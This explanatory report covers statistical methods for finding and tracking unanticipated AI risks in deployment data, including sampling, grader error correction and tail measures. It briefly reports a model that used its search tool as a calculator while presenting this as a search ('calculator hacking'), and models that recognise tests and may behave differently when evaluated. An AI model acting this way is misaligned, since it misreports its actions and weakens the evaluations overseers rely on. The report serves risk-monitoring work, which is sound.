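# Tracking Unanticipated AI Risks from Deployment Data

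## What an unanticipated risk is, and why tests before release miss some

Developers test new AI systems before release for failures that somebody has already thought of, such as giving false medical advice or helping with a cyberattack. Other failures appear only once people use the system. An unanticipated risk is one that was not on any list of things to test for when the developer released the system. Any evidence of it lies in deployment data, which are records of the released system in real use, such as logs of conversations and actions, user feedback and incident reports. Whether anyone can find and track such risks systematically from those records, rather than by chance, is partly a statistical question.

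For example, GPT-5.1, one of the language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, sometimes used its web search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI was not tracking this category of behavior at the time.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk in *Framing Risk* (2023) as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. For a chatbot, the probability is expressed as a rate, the number of times a failure type occurs per 100,000 assistant turns. A failure type is a named kind of misbehaviour that someone can count, and a turn is one reply by the model. A rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, the value that people expected from tests, a forecast or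 an earlier period. The deviation is the difference between the observed value and the baseline. Most failures have minor consequences, and the most severe outcomes lie in the tail, the rare, extreme end of the distribution.

The choice of baseline affects how large a new model's risk appears. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers of the most capable systems compare a new model with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A developer that always compares with its last model can report a small deviation every time while the total risk keeps rising.

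### Three cases that people confuse

Sometimes the type of failure is already known and only its rate is unexpected. Calculator hacking had become a known category by the time of GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues' method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the rate in real traffic was 35.2. Comparing the observed count with the forecast was enough to expose the deviation.

A known type of failure can also appear in a population or use where nobody looked for it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, gives a small example involving language that implies the chatbot has a physical body. In one set of conversations with AI companions, a language model acting as judge flagged far more of this language than purpose-trained classifiers did. Much of it was in role-play stage directions, which were missing from the classifiers'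 synthetic training data. People could disagree about whether such stage directions are failures at all, and new uses will often raise similar doubts.

There are also failure types that nobody had listed, as with calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 came out. A grader (the model or person that labels each sampled output for a failure type) cannot count a type it has no instructions for, so someone has to find the type first.

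Reviewers cannot always tell whether a failure is new or a variant of a known one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a usable rule: two incidents belong to different types if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. Suppose a developer already tests for invented citations. A fix for those would probably not stop a model from running sums through its browser ("calculator hacking"), so that counts as a separate type. Reviewers have to guess what a fix would do, so two of them may split the same incidents differently, and the number of "new" types they report will depend partly on how finely they split.

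Of these cases, only the unlisted type is fully unanticipated. A known type in a new population or use also counts if no test on the list covered that population or use. A known type at an unexpected rate does not count, because the risk was on the list and only the estimate was wrong. It still matters, because under NIST's definition, a twentyfold error in the rate makes the estimated risk wrong by the same factor if the consequences of each case stay the same.

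An emergent risk arises only with scale, with new uses, or through interaction with people, tools or other AI systems. The label describes where a risk comes from, whether or not anyone foresaw it, so it can apply in any of the three cases. A developer may well foresee an emergent risk, such as some users coming to depend on a companion chatbot. A risk can also be unanticipated without being emergent, if a test would have revealed the failure but no one thought to run it.

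*Quick-Start Guide for Using CSF 2.0* (Quinn, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a draft NIST guide to cybersecurity, found no widespread consensus on the meaning of either "emerging risk" or "emergent risk". It also separates risks that are unknown to some organisations from risks that are unknown to all, a distinction that is helpful for AI as well. A developer that has missed a failure type already described by a competitor needs to read more widely, but evidence of a type that nobody has described has to come from the data.

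### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, already recommends this kind of tracking. It divides their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under MEASURE 3.1, in the framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks organisations to have the people, approaches and documentation to keep finding and tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". The evidence can include how a system was meant to perform and how it really performs in use. In effect, NIST is asking them to track how observed performance deviates from an intended baseline. Under MEASURE 3.2, NIST asks organisations to consider tracking approaches for settings where risks are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques", or where no metrics exist yet.

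Most of the measure function concerns risks that an organisation has already identified. NIST's items on safety, security, privacy and fairness refer to what the organisation found in the earlier map function, and even the heading of the category that contains MEASURE 3.1 refers to "identified AI risks". Besides MEASURE 3.1, the framework offers little for a risk that nobody mapped. It has some provisions for collecting feedback from users and affected communities, and under MANAGE 2.3 organisations follow procedures to respond to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified".

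MEASURE 3.1 and 3.2 set a goal but name no method. They don't specify how many conversations to sample, how to search them, or how large a gap between intended and actual performance should cause concern. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which it describes as voluntary and as neither a checklist nor a set of steps. The Playbook's text on 3.2, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2*, mentions "systematic methods for risk tracking" without explaining what makes a method systematic. Some vagueness is reasonable because the framework has to cover a bank's credit model as well as a chatbot, but an organisation could arguably meet MEASURE 3.1 with a complaints inbox and a quarterly meeting. NIST is now revising the framework.

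### Why more testing is not enough

More testing before release cannot fully replace tracking risks afterward. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* points out that evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are finite and cannot cover everything that happens once a changing population of real users has access to a system. This limitation combines four separate problems, and running more tests helps with only some of them.

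Coverage is narrow because a test suite contains only the failures that its builders listed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that to measure a new type of undesired behaviour, developers have to know which harm to measure and build a new evaluation. Older industries have methods for imagining failures in advance. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each system parameter and work out what each departure from the design would cause. Ziosi and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI strains such methods, which engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems, and that existing techniques capture unknown risks poorly. Published taxonomies of AI risks reduce blind spots, but they can also make a list of risks seem complete when it is not.

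Test prompts are also unrepresentative, usually on purpose. Developers pick handwritten traps, synthetic scenarios and known attacks because these are likely to provoke a failure. This is the right choice for stress-testing, and Williams and colleagues still regard such tests as crucial for that purpose, but the results are not a reliable guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are a fair test of how well such results predict ordinary use, since they are real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts results correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 7 of them, about as many as expected by chance. Thirteen cases are a small sample, but a test that tracked real use well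 should have done better.

Even if every test prompt were perfectly typical, tests would miss some failures because they include too few queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure occurs with probability p on each query, independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in m queries is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing at least one case, while a billion queries would contain about 10,000 cases. A few queries also carry a disproportionate share of the risk because they are far more likely than the rest to elicit the behaviour, and a small test will probably include none of them. Larger tests help, but even OpenAI's large-scale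 method, which replays past conversations with a new model, cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The cue can be as simple as an exam-style question. In Williams and colleagues' measurements, a detector model classed nearly every transcript from traditional tests as a test, compared with about one in twenty real conversations. Recognition biases a test's results only if it changes what the model does, and researchers at OpenAI report that it has already influenced evaluations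 that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour. Adding more tests of the same recognisable kind would not correct this bias.

Deployment data ease three of these problems, since the prompts, the volume and the setting are all real. They help less with coverage, because someone still has to recognise an unlisted failure in the logs. Another drawback is that a failure may already have harmed people by the time the data exist.

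### What "systematic" means

A developer who reads complaints and scrolls through logs may find real problems but does not know what the search missed. Systematic tracking has to meet stricter conditions, five of which an outsider could check.

1. A stated sample. The developer discloses which records it drew and which it left out. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly at random but excluded, among other things, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so their rates describe only the traffic that remained.
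2. A repeatable procedure. A second run on the same data should give nearly the same counts. In practice this means fixing the grader's instructions in advance and leaving them alone.
3. Known error rates, covering both false alarms and misses. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand will report about 100 cases per 100,000 where there are none, nearly three times the rate that Williams and colleagues observed for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.
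4. A stated detection threshold, the lowest rate at which a given sample and review procedure would almost certainly find a new failure type. Williams and colleagues set theirs beforehand at about 0.003%, or 3 per 100,000. Over a billion turns, a failure at that rate would occur 30,000 times.
5. Forecasts that can turn out wrong. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before examining the results, and the data gave no support to one of them, that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that each rate stays where it was under the previous model.

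These conditions are easier to meet for known failure types than for unlisted ones. A developer cannot measure a grader's error rate on a type that nobody has defined, or forecast how often that type will occur. It can predict that no new type will appear above the detection threshold, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, and their audit found none. How reassuring this is depends on whether the search is as sensitive as the threshold implies. So far, the evidence for that is that the same kind of audit detected one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in hindsight.

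## What deployment data record, what they leave out, and how they become counts

A developer can sample only what somebody recorded and kept, and no single organisation holds all the records of a released AI system. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) sorts these records into three kinds: where companies have built a model into products, how people use each application, and incidents and wider effects. Ziosi and colleagues use the same division and find that disclosure is mostly voluntary and rarely follows a common standard.

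### Who holds the records

Data on integration show which industries and countries use a model, and for what kinds of task. The developer knows its direct customers but often not what their products do with the model. Outsiders infer the rest from surveys, public registries and companies' own reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised usage statistics, some of them produced with tools that summarise groups of conversations so that nobody has to read individual ones. Such data seldom reveal failures, but they can supply the denominator for a failure rate. Forty dangerous answers about drug doses would be a high rate if people had asked a thousand such questions, but a low one if they had asked ten million.

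The company that runs an application holds its logs of conversations and actions, but a different company often built the model. OpenAI has ChatGPT's logs because it runs the application as well as building the model. If a bank builds a customer assistant on someone else's model, the bank has the fullest record of the assistant's mistakes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST review based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists among the main gaps that developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they find. Logs can contain personal data, so sharing may be unlawful without users' consent, and privacy promises to enterprise customers may also rule it out.

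Logs are the best basis for a rate because they contain ordinary turns as well as failures. User feedback, such as ratings and complaints, leaves out most ordinary turns. Dissatisfied users have more reason to write than satisfied ones, so the share of complaints in feedback probably overstates the share of failures in use. But feedback understates some kinds of failure. A user who believes the model ran a web search has no reason to complain about calculator hacking, and a user who asked for forbidden content and got it is unlikely to report it.

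The best evidence on how well user reports reflect prevalence comes from a social network rather than a chatbot. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints are still worth reading for unanticipated risks, because users can report problems nobody has listed.

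### Incident databases

Public incident databases cover many companies and record consequences that logs do not show. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection, mostly of media reports. Its editors record "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and do not independently adjudicate every claim (Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles.

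*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists four filters an event must pass to appear in an incident database: someone can detect the harm, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record of it survives, and the record reaches the database. The biases at each stage multiply. If one kind of event has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, about two in three of the first kind get in, compared with one in sixteen of the second. The database would then contain about ten times as many events of the first kind even if both kinds were equally common.

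The events most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can draw attention to what happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that large, English-speaking companies are over-represented. Slow harms tend to go unrecorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes this partly to the two databases it used, which define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) likewise expects a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children to undercount harms such as growing dependency, which rarely produce one reportable event. It also warns that one product can generate many entries, so the totals count reports rather than distinct failures.

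The databases also lack a denominator, such as the number of times AI systems were used. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes this gap as a threat to the new laws on incident reporting. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, notes that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures harm per use, because the first tracks only the number of reports and the second divides incidents by the amount of news coverage.

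Reporting habits change as well. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI raises the number of reports, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine, and the second effect is probably larger. Companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban, have a different bias because they rise with spending on detection. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) treats the AI Incident Database as a record of reporting behaviour more than of how often harm occurs. Such a database is therefore a poor source for estimating rates, but it is reasonable to use it to identify types of failure, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a type exists.

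### What is usually missing

Four kinds of record are commonly missing even from a large developer's logs.

- Enterprise and API traffic. An API is the interface through which other software calls a model. Contracts often restrict what the developer may do with this traffic, and OpenAI's study, for example, left it out. Chat logs would reveal little about a failure that arises mainly inside companies' own tools. The companies have gaps too, because, as Rao and colleagues report, some staff use AI through personal accounts.
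- Conversations that users withhold, by refusing to let the developer use their data or by choosing a temporary chat.
- Open-weight models run elsewhere. Anyone can download such a model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer receives no logs at all.
- Consequences after the conversation ends. A log may contain bad medical advice, but it rarely shows whether the user followed it. Hospitals, which do follow their patients, have a similar problem. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that the true outcomes needed to check a clinical model are often late, expensive or unavailable. Some harms leave no trace in any log.

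The missing records probably differ from the rest, so a larger sample does not fill these gaps. For instance, people are likely to withhold conversations on sensitive subjects. Suppose that users withhold 20% of turns and that a failure is five times as common in those turns as in the visible ones. If the visible logs show 10 cases per 100,000 turns, the rate over all turns is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 18 per 100,000, which nobody can work out from the visible logs alone.

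Outside researchers have even less data to work with. One substitute is WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to the release of their anonymised transcripts. Anyone can check an analysis of the dataset, but people who accept such terms may not resemble ordinary users, and the models they talked to are old.

### Drawing the sample

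The simplest method is uniform sampling, in which every turn in the logs is equally likely to be selected. The share of failures in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the logs. Uniform sampling also favours no type of failure over another, which helps when nobody knows what to look for. But like a small test before release, it finds few rare cases. If failures occur in 3 of every 100,000 turns, a sample of 20,000 turns has only about a 45% chance of containing at least one.

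The alternative is to sample suspicious turns more heavily. An automatic classifier that takes little compute gives each turn a risk score, and turns with higher scores get a greater chance of selection. The share of failures in this sample is much higher than in the full logs, but reviewers can correct for this because they know each turn's chance of selection. They weight each failure by one divided by that chance, so a failure with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 failures in the estimate for the full logs.

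Here is an invented example with a million turns, of which the classifier marks 20,000 as suspicious:

| | Suspicious turns | All other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the logs | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Actual failures (unknown to reviewers) | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Turns reviewed | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Failures found, on average | 150 | 1 |
| Weight of each failure | 2 | 100 |
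| Estimated failures | 300 | 100 |

The raw share is 151 failures in 19,800 turns, or about 763 per 100,000. With the weights, the estimate is 400 failures in a million turns, or 40 per 100,000, which is correct. A uniform sample of the same size would have contained about 8 failures.

"Unbiased" here means correct on average over many possible samples. The reviewers could easily have found zero or two failures among the ordinary turns, which would have made the estimate 30 or 50 per 100,000. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 10 per 100,000 with this design and 14 with a uniform sample of the same size, a modest improvement given that this design finds 19 times as many failures. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the few failures that the classifier missed, each of which carries a weight of 100.

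Dobi and colleagues run a more refined version daily. An item's selection weight is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant matters because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power produced a sample with 20% violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. An outdated classifier widened the interval by up to 63% but introduced almost no bias.

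Weighted sampling can make unlisted failures harder to find. People build classifiers to detect failures they already know, so a new type may well get low scores. In the example above, a failure type that never looked suspicious would turn up about half as often as in a uniform sample of the same size. Developers therefore have good reason to draw part of their review sample uniformly, even if this seems an inefficient way to count the failures they already track.

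### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader then decides which sampled turns are failures. At this scale, the grader is usually a language model with written instructions. Its accuracy has two components, sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and specificity (the share of non-failures it leaves unflagged).

If the true rate is 3 per 100,000 turns and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, then in 100,000 turns the grader catches 2.7 of the 3 real cases on average. It also wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,997 turns (0.1%). A developer who counted all of the roughly 103 flags as real cases would report a rate about 34 times the true one.

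For rare failures, false alarms distort the count far more than misses do. A grader that misses 10% of cases lowers the count by 10%, whatever the true rate. The number of false alarms hardly depends on the true rate, so they can make up most of the count when real cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their graders' instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while requiring a minimum sensitivity. They also treat a sudden rise in a measured rate as suspect until they have graded the same items again and experts have checked the most influential ones.

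Misses are a more serious problem when they are systematic. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation under tone of voice. These scores did not affect the final pass or fail. The check had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that people had found.

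The conversations came from a script that favoured difficult scenarios, so the grader would probably do better on ordinary traffic. Even so, a count of zero may mean only that the grader had nowhere to record the failure.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The share of turns flagged is the share of real cases caught plus the share of innocent turns wrongly flagged. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

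true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00102697. Subtracting 0.001 gives a numerator of 0.00002697, and dividing that by the denominator of 0.899 gives 0.00003, or 3 per 100,000.

This correction depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the true specificity is 99.9% but the developer uses 99.92%, the estimate rises from 3 to about 25 per 100,000. If the developer uses 99.88%, the estimate is about −19, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets such negative results to zero. When no turns are flagged, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100, the formula cannot recover any failures, however many there are.

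As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, developers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a collection of cases that people have also labelled. In this example, people would have to check roughly 100,000 turns without a failure to know the false alarm rate to within about 20 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. For a margin of 2 per 100,000, they would need about 10 million. Anyone who could label that many turns by hand could count the failures directly, without the grader.

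The correction works much better for common failures. The grader in the peer-review study had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, measured on only 164 pairs of comments. If such a grader flagged 30% of cases, the corrected share would be about 32%, and an error of 0.02 percentage points in its specificity would barely change that estimate.

A grader's error rates measured on one model may not hold for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with graders that marked two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' results could make the better model look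 worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. A developer that reuses last year's error rates on a new model could likewise report an improvement when the failure rate had risen.

Fiedler recommends checking the quality score before trusting a correction. This is sensible for common outcomes, but a high score is not enough for rare ones. The grader in the 3-per-100,000 example scores 0.899, but its corrected estimate is almost useless unless the grader's specificity is known to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

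### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference also uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large machine-labelled one. The analyst calculates the share of failures in the large sample from the machine labels, then subtracts the amount by which the machine-labelled share exceeds the human-labelled share in the small sample. This method does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

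Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 conversations. People and the grader both label another 500, drawn at random from the same traffic. The grader flags 13% of these and the people flag 10%, so the grader overstates the rate by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%. The human labels alone would have given 10%, but the grader flagged more of the 500 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain slightly more failures than usual. If the grader and the people disagreed on 25 of the 500 conversations, the standard error would fall from about 1.3 points with human labels alone to about 1.0.

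Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, and that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. They also examine a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human share in small sample + λ × (machine share in large sample − machine share in small sample)

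Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine's labels. The best value depends on how closely the machine's labels follow the human ones. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ degraded less than Rogan–Gladen as graders got worse, but PPI++ needs new human labels for each model.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the software library glide, shows what routine use might look like. In its simulation, a grader labels 100 conversations a week and people also label 20 of them. The true rate of fabricated statements is 28%, and the grader overstates it by 10 points. After 50 weeks with no change in the true rate, the running estimate was 29.9%, much closer to the true rate than the grader's figure alone would have been.

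The human labels are also imperfect. When two people separately labelled 80 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 flagged by both. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. The correction adjusts the machine's count to match what people notice, so the corrected count may still be too low.

Prediction-powered inference does not make the estimate reliable for very rare failures either. At a rate of 3 per 100,000, a human-labelled sample of 10,000 turns would probably contain no real cases and about 10 false alarms from the grader. The basic method would then have a standard error of about 32 per 100,000, roughly ten times the rate. PPI++ would avoid most of this noise by setting λ, the weight on the grader's labels, to about 0.03, which almost ignores the grader.

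For a rare failure of a known type, the grader works better as a filter, with people reading everything it flags. In a million turns, it would flag about 1,027, and readers would confirm about 27 of those as failures, a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 turns. This review would remove the false alarms but not find the failures the grader missed. Even if people checked a random 10,000 of the unflagged turns and found no failures, the grader could still be missing up to about 30 per 100,000. Unless the developer has good evidence of the grader's sensitivity from elsewhere, it should report the 2.7 as a minimum.

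## Why averages hide rare harms, and what the shape of a distribution shows

After grading, a developer has to reduce thousands of scores to a few numbers, usually averages. A failure rate is also an average, because each turn counts as 1 if it contains the failure and 0 if it does not. For example, the rate of calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues measured is the average of many zeros and a few ones. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems in operation, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

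Multiplying the average harm per session by the number of sessions gives the total harm, but doesn't show whether that harm is spread thinly over everyone or falls on a few people.

### Two systems with the same average

Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each have 100,000 sessions, and a grader scores the harm in every session from 0 upwards. Every session with A scores 0.01. With B, 99,990 sessions score 0 and ten score 100. The scores add up to 1,000 for each chatbot, so both averages are 0.01.

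| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99.995th percentile | 0.01 | 100 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 100 |
| Sessions scoring 1 or more, per 100,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% of sessions | 0.01 | 100 |
| Variance | 0 | about 1 |
| Skewness | undefined | about 100 |

The two systems have the same mean. Their medians and 99.9th percentiles differ slightly, but in a way that makes B look safer. A developer could report the 99.9th percentile as a measure of extremes and still miss all ten severe sessions.

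If the scores measure harm exactly and harms simply add up, B has done the same damage as the other system, and Banerjee and Raju's definition rates them as equal by design. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject such definitions. They describe risk as probability "and" consequence rather than probability times consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. This seems right for AI harms, since some, such as a death, are irreversible and not obviously equivalent to any number of small annoyances.

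The difference also matters in practice to someone who cares only about the total, because system B's average is harder to estimate from a sample. Any sample from system A gives the correct average. A random sample of 10,000 sessions from system B has about a 35% chance of containing no severe session, which would give an average of 0, and about a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would give at least double the true average.

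### What each summary measures and misses

Call the scores x₁ to xₙ and their mean x̄. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

s² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The variance separates A from B but does not show where the spread comes from. A system in which half the sessions score 0 and half score 2 has a variance of 1, the same as system B, but has no severe sessions.

Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are, and it is positive when the long tail is on the high side:

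skewness = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)³ / s³

Dividing by s³ cancels the units, so skewness does not depend on how bad the bad cases are. System B's skewness would still be about 100 if its ten severe sessions had each scored 1 instead of 100.

A quantile is a cut-off below which a given share of the scores falls:

q(p) = the smallest x for which at least a share p of the scores are x or lower

The 99th percentile is written q(0.99). A quantile does not depend on how large the values above it are, so the 99.995th percentile of system B would stay at 100 even if its worst session had scored a million.

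Quantiles are also unreliable when many scores are equal, as happens when most sessions score 0. Exactly 99.99% of system B's scores are 0, so its 99.99th percentile is 0 under the definition above, but 100 under an equally respectable definition that requires more than a share p. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that in such cases the sample estimate keeps jumping between the two values, however large the sample grows.

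The exceedance curve gives, for each level of severity, the share of cases at or above it:

E(x) = (number of scores that are x or higher) / n

Kaplan and Garrick build an exceedance curve by listing scenarios from mildest to worst and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the nuclear industry began using such curves in the 1960s, with the number of deaths as the measure of severity. A full exceedance curve shows the whole distribution of scores, but curves are harder to compare than single numbers. If two curves cross, one system has more mild failures and the other more severe ones, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

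A curve also describes a model's behavior only on the inputs used to produce it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model's reply would reach a given severity, such as an extreme length, and found that this probability varied substantially with the set of prompts. They present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often these failures happen in real use.

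Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst cases:

ES(p) = the average of the k highest scores, where k = n × (1 − p)

System B's expected shortfall depends heavily on the share chosen. It is 100 over the worst 0.01% of sessions, 1 over the worst 1% and 0.2 over the worst 5%. Tied scores can also cause errors. A program that averages every score at or above the 99.99th percentile might use 0 as the cut-off, include all 100,000 sessions and return 0.01 instead of 100. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids this by averaging exactly the worst share, splitting tied scores where necessary. Expected shortfall is still an average, so it would be the same if one of the ten severe sessions had scored 1,000 and the other nine 0.

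*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts using expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of each model's harm scores (about 45 prompts). It reports that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its overall results look less dramatic. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed places when ranked by tail average instead of mean. Claude had a slightly lower mean (0.449 against 0.463) and a slightly higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). The mean was therefore a decent guide to the tail on these prompts, but it would probably be a worse guide in deployment, where severe cases are much rarer than in a test of sensitive prompts.

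### Several peaks

A histogram shows how many scores fall at each level. If it has two peaks, the scores probably come from two groups of users or two kinds of use, and the average may describe neither.

Suppose a grader rates signs of emotional dependence from 0 to 20, and 95% of users score about 1 while the other 5% score about 9. The average is 1.4. If the second group grows to 10% of users, the average rises to 1.8. It would also rise to 1.8 if the group stayed at 5% but its scores rose to 17. The first change means different people are using the product, while the second would be alarming. A histogram would show the difference, because the second peak would grow in the first case and move to the right in the second.

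A distribution with a single peak can still be a mixture of different groups. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores of the same spread form one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and a small group can disappear into the tail of a large one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that most sampled users had neutral or practical conversations, while a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most of the study's classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The automated labels included some errors, but a gap that large is enough to make a combined average misleading.

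*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much a subgroup can differ from the whole. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. About 76 of every 100,000 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The two figures use different thresholds, so their ratio means little, but a developer who saw only the first would not guess the second.

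Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why. As in the dependence example, the model may have changed, or the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the share of cases above a level x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x rises. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of cases at or above x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest possible value, and a lower α means a heavier tail.

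A Pareto distribution with α of about 1.16 produces the "80/20" pattern, in which the worst 20% of cases cause 80% of the harm. The true mean is then 7.2 times the smallest value, and about nine in ten cases fall below the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that a sample mean is a poor guide to the true one, because rare events determine the mean and it takes a great deal of data to observe them. Halving the typical error of the sample mean takes about 150 times as much data for this distribution, compared with four times as much for most familiar distributions.

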